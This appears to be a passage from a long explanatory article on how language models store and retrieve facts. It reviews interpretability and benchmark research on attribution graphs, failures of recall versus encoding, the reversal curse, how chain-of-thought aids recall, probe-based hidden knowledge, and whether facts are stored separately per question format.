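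Suppose someone writes "the famous university of" instead. The extra word might make the relation heads promote famous universities more strongly, adding 0.5 to the scores of both Cambridge and Harvard. Cambridge then overtakes Manchester, 6.2 to 6.0. The weights and their associations with Turing are the same, but greedy decoding now gives a different university. If these were the only four candidates and the temperature were 1, the probability of Manchester would fall only from 54% to 42%. So a modest shift in probabilities can change the answer when two candidates are close.

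In a real network, an extra word would probably change every row a little. The balance between the rows also varies with the question. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of the subject heads, the model's loss rose by 250% on questions about which country a landmark is in, but by only 17% on questions about an athlete's sport. Removing that of the relation heads raised the loss by 710% on the landmark questions and 254% on the sport questions.

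The separation of roles was less clear in a larger model, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. One relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it read only from the words "plays the sport of", because earlier heads had already carried information about the athlete to those words. When the researchers blocked that transfer, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. They expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits than the ones they found.

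### From Dallas to Austin

Some prompts require a fact about something they never mention. For example, completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowing the capital of Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes this prompt with "Austin".

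A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a *replacement model*. It approximates the MLP layers using 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to one recognisable concept. For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions by changing the strength of features in Claude itself.

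In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and Claude named the capital of some other state. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, Claude produced something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

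The swap is good evidence for two steps, because if Claude had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, we would not expect the swap to change its answer to Sacramento. The first association, from Dallas to Texas, supplies part of the key for the second. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used a shortcut at the same time.

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths contributing to the output for almost every prompt they investigated. For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, one path raised the score of "basketball" through features specific to Jordan, and another raised the scores of sports in general because the prompt contained the word "sport". These paths resemble the subject and relation heads in Pythia. The finding that several paths usually contribute suggests that the additive account isn't limited to small research models.

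This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They published examples where it worked, and say that even these explanations cover a small fraction of what happens in the model. The model might process the other prompts quite differently.

The graphs also left out why an attention head read from one word instead of another, though they showed what information it carried. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this by splitting each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position doing the reading and one at the position it might read from.

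Kamath and colleagues used the new method on yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they clashed. Injecting a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Claude retrieves the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

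The same heads seemed to help Claude check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that it calculated the total first. These preliminary results, from a few prompts, suggest that naming a banana's colour and checking a proposed colour can involve different computations, even though both depend on what the model learned about bananas.

### Familiar names and missing facts

A lookup can also fail because the fact isn't there. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without formatting it as a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". Claude had no information about anyone with that name, but sentences like this usually end with a sport. When they instead asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of such a sports figure.

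Post-training added a circuit that makes Claude apologise for being unable to answer. The features for being unable to answer are active by default whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation with the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default so that Claude can answer "Basketball".

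To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. Claude stopped apologising and named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave responses such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

This circuit can fail when Claude recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. Claude recognises Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude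 declined to answer the question about Karpathy.

Adding up scores might also explain the wrong answer. Karpathy's name would raise the scores of answers related to deep learning, the request would raise the scores of paper titles, and a famous deep learning paper would get both increases. Lindsey and colleagues didn't break the score down this way, but they described the answer as a reasonable guess based on his field.

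The circuit only partly explains when Claude declines to answer. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Still, the form of a prompt can matter a lot. With the same weights, Claude named Batkin's sport in one context and wrote that it had no record of him in another.

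### Is a prompt like a memory address?

According to step 2 of the argument, what a model has learned comes out in use only when the model continues a prompt. People sometimes compare the prompt to an address in a computer's memory, which is a number that identifies one location. Reading an address returns the contents of that location, regardless of what the next location contains.

With the weights fixed, the prompt determines which learned associations affect the output. The subject and the relation together narrow down the answer, much as a row and a column identify one cell in a table. Blocking either of them seriously impaired recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

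A prompt can specify a relation without naming it. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". This prompt contains neither the word "nationality" nor the answer. To complete the list, a model has to infer the relation from what it has learned about Einstein and Newton, then retrieve the corresponding fact about Curie.

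Huang and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer whose MLP they had built in advance as an associative memory. They trained only the attention layer, and taught the model to write the relation before the answer, a very short chain of thought. As few as eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, because the facts were already in the MLP and the model only had to learn how to retrieve them. The researchers also proved that this simplified model couldn't get more than a third of the answers right without training to write the relation first.

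In Pythia, the score for one answer was a sum of contributions from many heads and MLP layers, some of which would have promoted the same thing whatever the question was. A prompt is therefore more like a query to an associative memory, which returns a blend, than a pointer to a single location. But that comparison describes only one lookup. In the Dallas example, the network had to produce "Texas" internally before it could find Austin, so part of the key wasn't in the prompt.

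A prompt also affects the model's whole computation, whereas a memory address changes neither what is stored there nor how the computer reads it. The prompt can determine whether the model uses the circuit for declining to answer, and perhaps whether it retrieves a banana's colour or checks a colour that the user has proposed. A model can also produce a plausible answer that it hasn't stored, such as the title of a paper Andrej Karpathy might have written, which an empty memory location can't do.

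So a prompt selects facts by setting how much each association contributes to the result. This supports step 2, but it doesn't mean every rewording retrieves something different. If ten contributions favour Paris as the capital of France, changing one of them will hardly matter. The Turing example needed only a small change because its two leading candidates were 0.3 apart. Rewording should therefore cause the most trouble when the leading candidates are close, though none of these experiments tested that directly. The experiments mostly used short prompts linking a subject to one attribute, and the models were small or are now old, so the details may well differ in current systems.

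## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it if the prompt doesn't activate the right associations strongly enough. For example, a model asked which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk should answer Oasis. If it names another band, it may never have learned where Oasis first played, or it may have learned this from a sentence about Oasis and be unable to recall the band when given the club. An ordinary test marks the answer wrong in either case.

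*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares a fact missing from a model's weights to an empty shelf, and a fact that is stored but can't be recalled to a lost key. Failed recall can lead a model to give contradictory answers. Suppose a model names the right club when asked about Oasis, but names another band when asked about the club. The two answers conflict, even though the training data may never have contained conflicting claims.

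### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Calderon and colleagues wanted definitions that would also work for commercial models with secret weights, so they rely only on what a model writes. They put each question to the model eight times at a temperature of 1, and another model marks the answers. The grade of a question *q* is the share of its answers that are right:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

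Here $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. (Answers too vague to mark don't count.) The two definitions for a fact *f* are then:

$$\text{the model encodes } f \iff \exists\, q \in E_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

$$\text{the model knows } f \iff \forall\, q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The set $E_f$ contains two tasks that resemble text the model probably saw in training, and $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it usually produces the fact on either task, and as knowing it only if it usually gets all four questions right.

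One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia page on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In one encoding task, the model has to continue the page's text from the word "bassist". In the other, it gets nearly the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name, because an assistant might continue the text alone in some other reasonable way.

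The four questions don't include the passage. Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist, whose name comes after the band's in the passage. One stays close to the passage's wording and the other uses everyday language. Two *reverse* questions give Paterson's name and ask for the band, in the same two styles. The model answers all four with and without *thinking* (any chain of thought before the answer). The encoding tasks never allow thinking, because a model could use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored.

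This fact could fit any of five profiles. The scores below are invented, and each is the number of correct answers out of eight.

| Better encoding task | Worst question, no thinking | Worst question, with thinking | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Encoding failure |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | Recall failure |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | Direct recall |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | Recall with thinking |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | Inference without encoding |

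A model with a recall failure can finish the Wikipedia sentence about Paterson but can't reliably answer all four questions, even with thinking. "Inference without encoding" covers cases where the model worked out the answer from other facts or guessed it, as well as cases where the model had encoded the fact but the encoding tasks missed it.

### What thirteen models could recall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact comes with ten questions: the two encoding tasks, the four ordinary questions, and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, chose the facts and wrote the questions, using web search to discard any that had more than one answer. The researchers checked 237 suspicious facts by hand and removed 43. They then collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 Google and OpenAI models.

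These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
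| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts directly despite having encoded them, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Newer models have appeared since the study, so these percentages may be out of date for the strongest systems.

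Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, so it would appear to have a large recall problem even though no question was harder than any other. This example exaggerates the effect, because results on real questions about the same fact are far from independent. GPT-5 also failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded. The answer to a direct question is the same name the model had produced in an encoding task, so removing the passage does make a difference.

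Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model that encodes more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. The largest model directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6% for the smallest.

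Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most visited. A popular fact probably appears in many wordings in the training data, and O'Neill and colleagues found that varied wording makes a fact easier to use. Nobody can check this explanation for Gemini without its training data, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears there.

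Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with everyday versions in 104 statistical tests, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant effect of wording after correcting for the number of tests. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier findings about sensitive prompts, because the tests compared overall success rates, which would stay the same if rewording turned as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The researchers had also removed ambiguous questions, which are probably the ones where wording matters most.

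### The reversal curse

The direction of a question did affect accuracy, as it had in earlier models. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time. When given the parent's name, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Cruise, and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time.

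Some of this could be because people write about Tom Cruise far more than about his mother. To control what the models had seen, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then couldn't answer who composed Abyssal Melodies. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that nothing from earlier training would conflict with them. Some of the invented celebrities always appeared with the name first, and others with the description first. When given the part that had always come second, the models were no more likely to produce the matching first part than a random alternative.

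*The Reversal Curse* reports that models trained on statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" could not answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?", and that larger models had the same problem. A model can reverse such a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores in the weights, not in understanding that Hawthorne and the composer are the same person.

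The training objective may explain why. The model only predicts what comes next, so a sentence that starts with Hawthorne's name trains it to recall the music from the name, but not the name from the music. This fits the finding by Meng and colleagues that the two directions of the Space Needle fact needed separate edits. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversed task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

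Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more data won't solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely even in trillions of tokens, so many will presumably occur in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models with standard training.

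The gap between direct and reverse questions was smaller in WikiProfile than in Berglund and colleagues' study. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the models had four answers to choose from, nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

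Models often recognise a reversed fact that they can't produce, but this doesn't show that the weights store both directions. In the multiple-choice version of the question about Bobby Paterson, "Love and Money" is one of the options. A model could start from that option, use the forward association to retrieve Paterson's name, and match it to the name in the question, without needing an association from Paterson to the band. The earlier experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggested that checking a proposed answer can involve a different computation from producing one.

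Thinking also almost removed the gap. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, leaving the two about 2 points apart. A model that lists several bands from the right time and place can check each one in the forward direction, though Calderon and colleagues didn't examine whether GPT-5 does this.

### Why thinking helps

Several studies have found that language models recall facts better when they use a chain of thought. It is less clear why this helps than why it helps with a long calculation, because remembering where Oasis first played requires no calculation. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the TriviaQA questions. It scored 45.2% when forced to skip its reasoning and 60.1% when allowed to reason.

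In models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts. Calderon and colleagues therefore conclude that thinking does not help these models mainly by making their guesses more varied, and so more likely to include a right one. Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to think and were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause by changing what was in a model's context when it gave its final answer. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can run with thinking on or off, on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. SimpleQA-Verified has difficult questions in realistic wording, while EntityQuestions uses fixed templates to ask for simple facts, such as who wrote a book.

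In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. With thinking off, the model got 20.6% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 45.7% of the EntityQuestions ones right. With this filler, it got 26.2% and 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. They conclude that the model uses the extra tokens for additional computation, which attention heads can draw on when the model produces its answer.

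The model got one question right with filler alone. With thinking off, it gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking on, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run in its reasoning. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but it answered incorrectly with the single sentence.

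On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. It never matched ordinary thinking, though the difference was fairly small on a single attempt. In another part of the study, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two benchmarks, about 2 points more than filler.

To test whether the content of the reasoning also matters, the researchers extracted the facts the model had written while thinking and removed those that only repeated the question or gave away the answer. Then they turned thinking off and put the remaining list in the model's prompt. This short list recovered most of the gain from thinking, measured by whether any of up to 100 attempts was right. Meaningless text of similar length helped considerably less, so related facts account for most of the gain that extra computation does not explain.

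For example, with thinking off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the 10th king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it that list but removed the statement that Birendra was the 10th. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the 7th king.

This makes sense if a prompt works like a query to an associative memory. A short question may be a poor match for the text from which the model learned the fact. When the model writes several related facts, they become part of the prompt and make it more like that text. The model is in effect writing its own version of the Wikipedia passage in an encoding task. These experiments don't show whether thinking and direct answers use the same weights. Researchers have tested that separately by removing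 some of the weights.

A model can also state false facts in its chain of thought. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 chains of thought per question. On EntityQuestions, chains with only correct facts led to the right answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% for chains with at least one invented fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Part of the gap exists because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question. Keeping only the chains with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

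Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, rewarding it for correct answers without grading its reasoning. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70% on new TriviaQA questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Reasoning that helps a model recall a fact may not look good to a human reader. The chains of thought became only slightly longer and didn't look better argued, but the trained model often wrote the right answer earlier.

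### Answers a model can rank but not write

Researchers with access to a network can also look for stored facts inside it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines *hidden knowledge* as the difference between what a model's internal state contains about the answer and what its output probabilities show.

They measure both in the same way. For each question, they collect correct and wrong answers, score each answer, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An *external* score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can also use its activations. For the internal score, they train a linear probe on other questions to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct.

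One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
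| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The model would write "BMW" about three-quarters of the time, but the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers, so the researchers added it to the list by hand.

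Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, *K* was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Some of these cases may be luck, particularly where there were few wrong answers to compare.

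The probe was less useful for improving the models' answers. Using it to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. Like a multiple-choice question, a probe supplies the correct answer and tests whether the model responds to it differently from the wrong ones. This is easier than producing the answer, so hidden knowledge by this definition is closer to recognition than to recall.

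Calderon and colleagues suggest that such facts may be dependent on context more than hidden, and that the right prompt could bring them out. Thinking seems to do this for some of them. In the 2026 study, Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA-Verified questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once in many attempts. If thinking had only made already likely answers more frequent, its advantage should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew.

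### Could the passage give the answer away?

The claim that models encode 95% to 98% of the facts in WikiProfile depends on encoding tasks that typically supply about 100 words of text. A capable model might infer the missing name from that text without having stored the fact. The study would then misclassify some facts that were never stored as stored but not recalled, and would overstate both how much models store and how often they fail to recall it.

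Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off for the encoding tasks and cut the passage before the answer appeared. They also had Gemini reject passages that made the answer easy to guess. For instance, "Iran" is too obvious if a passage gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and then says where the strait lies. About 36% of the candidate answers passed this and two other checks. The researchers also tried a much stricter threshold, requiring more than 99% of the marked answers to be right. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so occasional lucky guesses can't explain the result.

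A model could still meet the stricter threshold by making the same correct inference all eight times. The filter also relied on Gemini to identify answers that are easy to guess. One example in the researchers' instructions for writing questions concerns Erika Nordby, a Canadian from Edmonton whom doctors revived after two hours without a heartbeat. The missing word is "hypothermia", which a reader with some medical knowledge could work out. That example came from documents the researchers kept out of the benchmark, but similar cases may have got through. Gemma 3's smallest model encoded only 14% of the facts, so it evidently couldn't infer most answers from the passages, but a stronger model would be better at inference as well as memory.

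A more direct test would use passages about events that happened after the model's training ended. The model couldn't have stored those facts, so its score would show how often it can infer an answer from this kind of text. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the 95% to 98% comes from memory.

The results with thinking limit how much this matters. Without seeing any passage, GPT-5 answered all four questions about 83% of the facts, 61.6% directly and another 21.5% after thinking. So the passage could be responsible for at most the 12.2% that counted as encoded but were never recalled. Even if GPT-5 had stored none of those, it would still have needed thinking to recall more than a quarter of the facts it had stored.

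That calculation assumes that thinking retrieves facts rather than infers them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this gap doesn't rule out inference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They consider retrieval the simpler explanation because each question needs only one fact. The evidence also comes entirely from Wikipedia, which developers probably make sure to include in training, so models may well lack a larger share of facts from other sources.

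## Whether the same fact is stored separately for different kinds of question

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but marks the statement "The capital of France is Paris" as false. This should rarely happen if both answers come from one stored fact. A model has *task-invariance* if every form of question about a fact draws on the same store, much as every query to a well-designed database reads the same record. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested several language models for this property in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* and concluded that they largely lack it.

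A task here means a question format. The paper used six: finishing a plain sentence, filling a gap, answering an open question, choosing the right option from four, choosing the wrong option from two, and judging whether a statement is true. The first three require the model to produce the answer itself, such as "Paris". The other three usually include the answer in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise it.

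### Following facts through training

Elhelo and colleagues first looked at when facts appear during training. They used two OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, because the developers released *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. They tested the smaller model at 105 checkpoints on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. Each question came in ten wordings. They counted a fact as present in a format once the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They considered the model competent in a format once a quarter of the facts were present in that format.

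If all formats share one store, a fact that is present in one format should also be present in any other format the model is competent in:

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\ E(t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which fact *f* is present in format *t*, $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first at which it is present in any other format, and $E(t)$ is the first at which the model is competent in *t*. For example, if a model can finish "The capital of France is" at checkpoint 10 and becomes competent at open questions at checkpoint 12, it should be able to answer "What is the capital of France?" by checkpoint 12.

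The 7B model missed this deadline in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, and the 32B model missed it in 50.3% of cases. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the rates were 49.2% and 33.5%, so the larger model's result depends a lot on the definition of "present".

How often facts carried over also depended on the first format. Excluding true-or-false questions as the second format, facts that had appeared in a recognition format carried over only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts that had appeared in a format requiring the model to produce the answer. Elhelo and colleagues note that this difference is consistent with recognition requiring less knowledge.

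But a single store could explain that observation. A weak association between France and Paris might be enough to pick Paris over Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia, but not enough to make "Paris" the most likely word in the whole vocabulary. The model would then answer multiple-choice questions about the fact correctly long before open ones, even though both used the same association. The test scores a fact as either present or absent, so it can't distinguish a weak shared association from separate ones.

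This explanation works less well in the other direction. When the model could already produce a fact at the end of a sentence, it failed to produce it in the second format in 6% to 38% of cases, depending on the format. Some of these failures could still come from a format the model had only partly learned, because it counted as competent in a format if it got just a quarter of the facts right.

The researchers also ran a statistical test called an analysis of variance. It splits the log-probability of the right answer into an overall average, an effect of the fact, an effect of the format, an interaction between the two, and variation between wordings:

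$$\log p = \mu + \alpha_f + \beta_t + \gamma_{f,t} + \varepsilon$$

If retrieval of a fact did not depend on the format, a fact that was easier than another in one format would be easier by the same amount in every format, and the interaction $\gamma_{f,t}$ would be zero. The test rejected a zero interaction at every checkpoint. In the final 7B model, the interaction explained 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact, 3% for the format and 39% for different wordings of the same question.

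However, the interaction can be nonzero even if each fact is stored only once. Suppose France's association is stronger than Chad's, and log-probabilities rise twice as fast with the strength of the association in open questions as in multiple-choice ones. The gap between France and Chad would then be twice as large in open questions, which counts as an interaction. The test shows that some facts suit some formats better than others, but not why.

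### Removing a fact from one format

To find out whether different formats use different weights, Elhelo and colleagues examined the internals of four models, two from OLMo 2 and two from Gemma 2. They chose facts that the models answered well in every format. They also replaced sentence completion with two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country that contains a given landmark.

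For each combination of fact and format, a search learned which attention heads and MLP neurons to select. (A neuron here is one key in an MLP layer together with its value.) The search tried to satisfy three conditions while selecting as few components as possible:

1. **Necessity.** Switching off the selected components should reduce the model to guessing. For instance, it should no longer be able to answer "What is the capital of France?"
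2. **Sufficiency.** The researchers replaced "France" with a meaningless placeholder such as "xx", then copied in the selected components' activity from a run with the original question. The right answer should return.
3. **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect France's capital in other formats, or the capitals of other countries in the same format.

They then tested the selected components on wordings and other facts they had not used in the search. For official languages in the 7B OLMo 2 model, switching off the components cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the components' activity restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder.

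The results were similar in the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, although the researchers tested only two relations. Target accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%, and accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2%. Copying activity was less selective in one case, where the components for filling gaps also restored 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions.

Recognition formats were harder to isolate. The researchers gave each removal an *entanglement score*, which averages the share of the target's accuracy that survived, the damage to other facts and the damage to other formats, so a perfect removal scores 0. The average was 0.25 for true-or-false questions, 0.24 for choosing the wrong option and 0.15 for ordinary multiple choice, compared with 0.12 for open questions and 0.13 for filling gaps.

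This makes sense if recognition relies on a basic link between France and Paris that other formats also use. The search can't switch off that link without violating the specificity condition, so it leaves more of the target intact. But a score can also be high for reasons other than overlap. For example, a model that knows which countries Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia belong to can eliminate them and choose Paris without using the fact about France.

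The same removals help explain why a chain of thought improves recall. When the researchers removed the components for the format of the question, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights lost 20% to 72% of its accuracy on landmarks when answering directly, but only 12% to 30% with a chain of thought. They then removed the components for another format, choosing the most damaging one for each fact. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, while accuracy with a chain of thought fell by 11% to 31%.

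So the model seems to use components from several formats when it reasons in text. For example, if it writes "This landmark is in Egypt" while working on a multiple-choice question, it has stated the fact in a sentence and only needs to match it to an option. A chain of thought also has many more tokens where removing components can cause an error, which could explain some of the extra loss.

### Separate copies or separate routes

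Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models keep separate encodings of a fact for different formats. Another possibility is that the selected components are separate routes to one shared fact. These are the effects we would expect from removing different things:

| What the removal takes out | Same fact in other formats | Other facts in the same format |
|---|---|---|
| The only store of the fact | Damaged | Unaffected |
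| General machinery for the format | Unaffected | Damaged |
| A route from this format to this fact | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A copy of the fact for this format | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The experiment showed almost no damage in either column. This rules out two explanations, the only store and the general machinery, but the result is consistent with either a separate copy of the fact or a route to it. Elhelo and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds either way, because a route used for only one fact in one format already encodes which fact that is.

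Two separately stored copies of a fact could contradict each other, with Paris in one and Lyon in the other. Two routes to a single copy lead to the same answer unless one fails and leaves the model to guess.

The search also couldn't have selected a shared store, because the specificity condition penalises any component whose removal harms other formats. In the main experiment, the researchers also barred any component from being selected for the same fact in two formats. When they removed this restriction, the neurons selected for two formats still overlapped by only 5% on average, compared with 0.4% for random selections. But the specificity condition still applied, so the low overlap is partly a result of the method.

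The sufficiency test doesn't settle whether the fact is stored separately either. The activity that the researchers copied in could include the result of an earlier lookup elsewhere, and the rest of the network, including any shared store, was still running. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other weights may contribute in ways their method doesn't capture, and that they don't know how many sets of weights encode a given fact. Their results mainly describe well-known facts.

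Some evidence suggests that many questions share components. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for *entity cells*, single neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing and tripling the activity of the cell for Barack Obama cut a normalised measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Donald Trump barely changed. The intervention caused a similarly selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities they tested.

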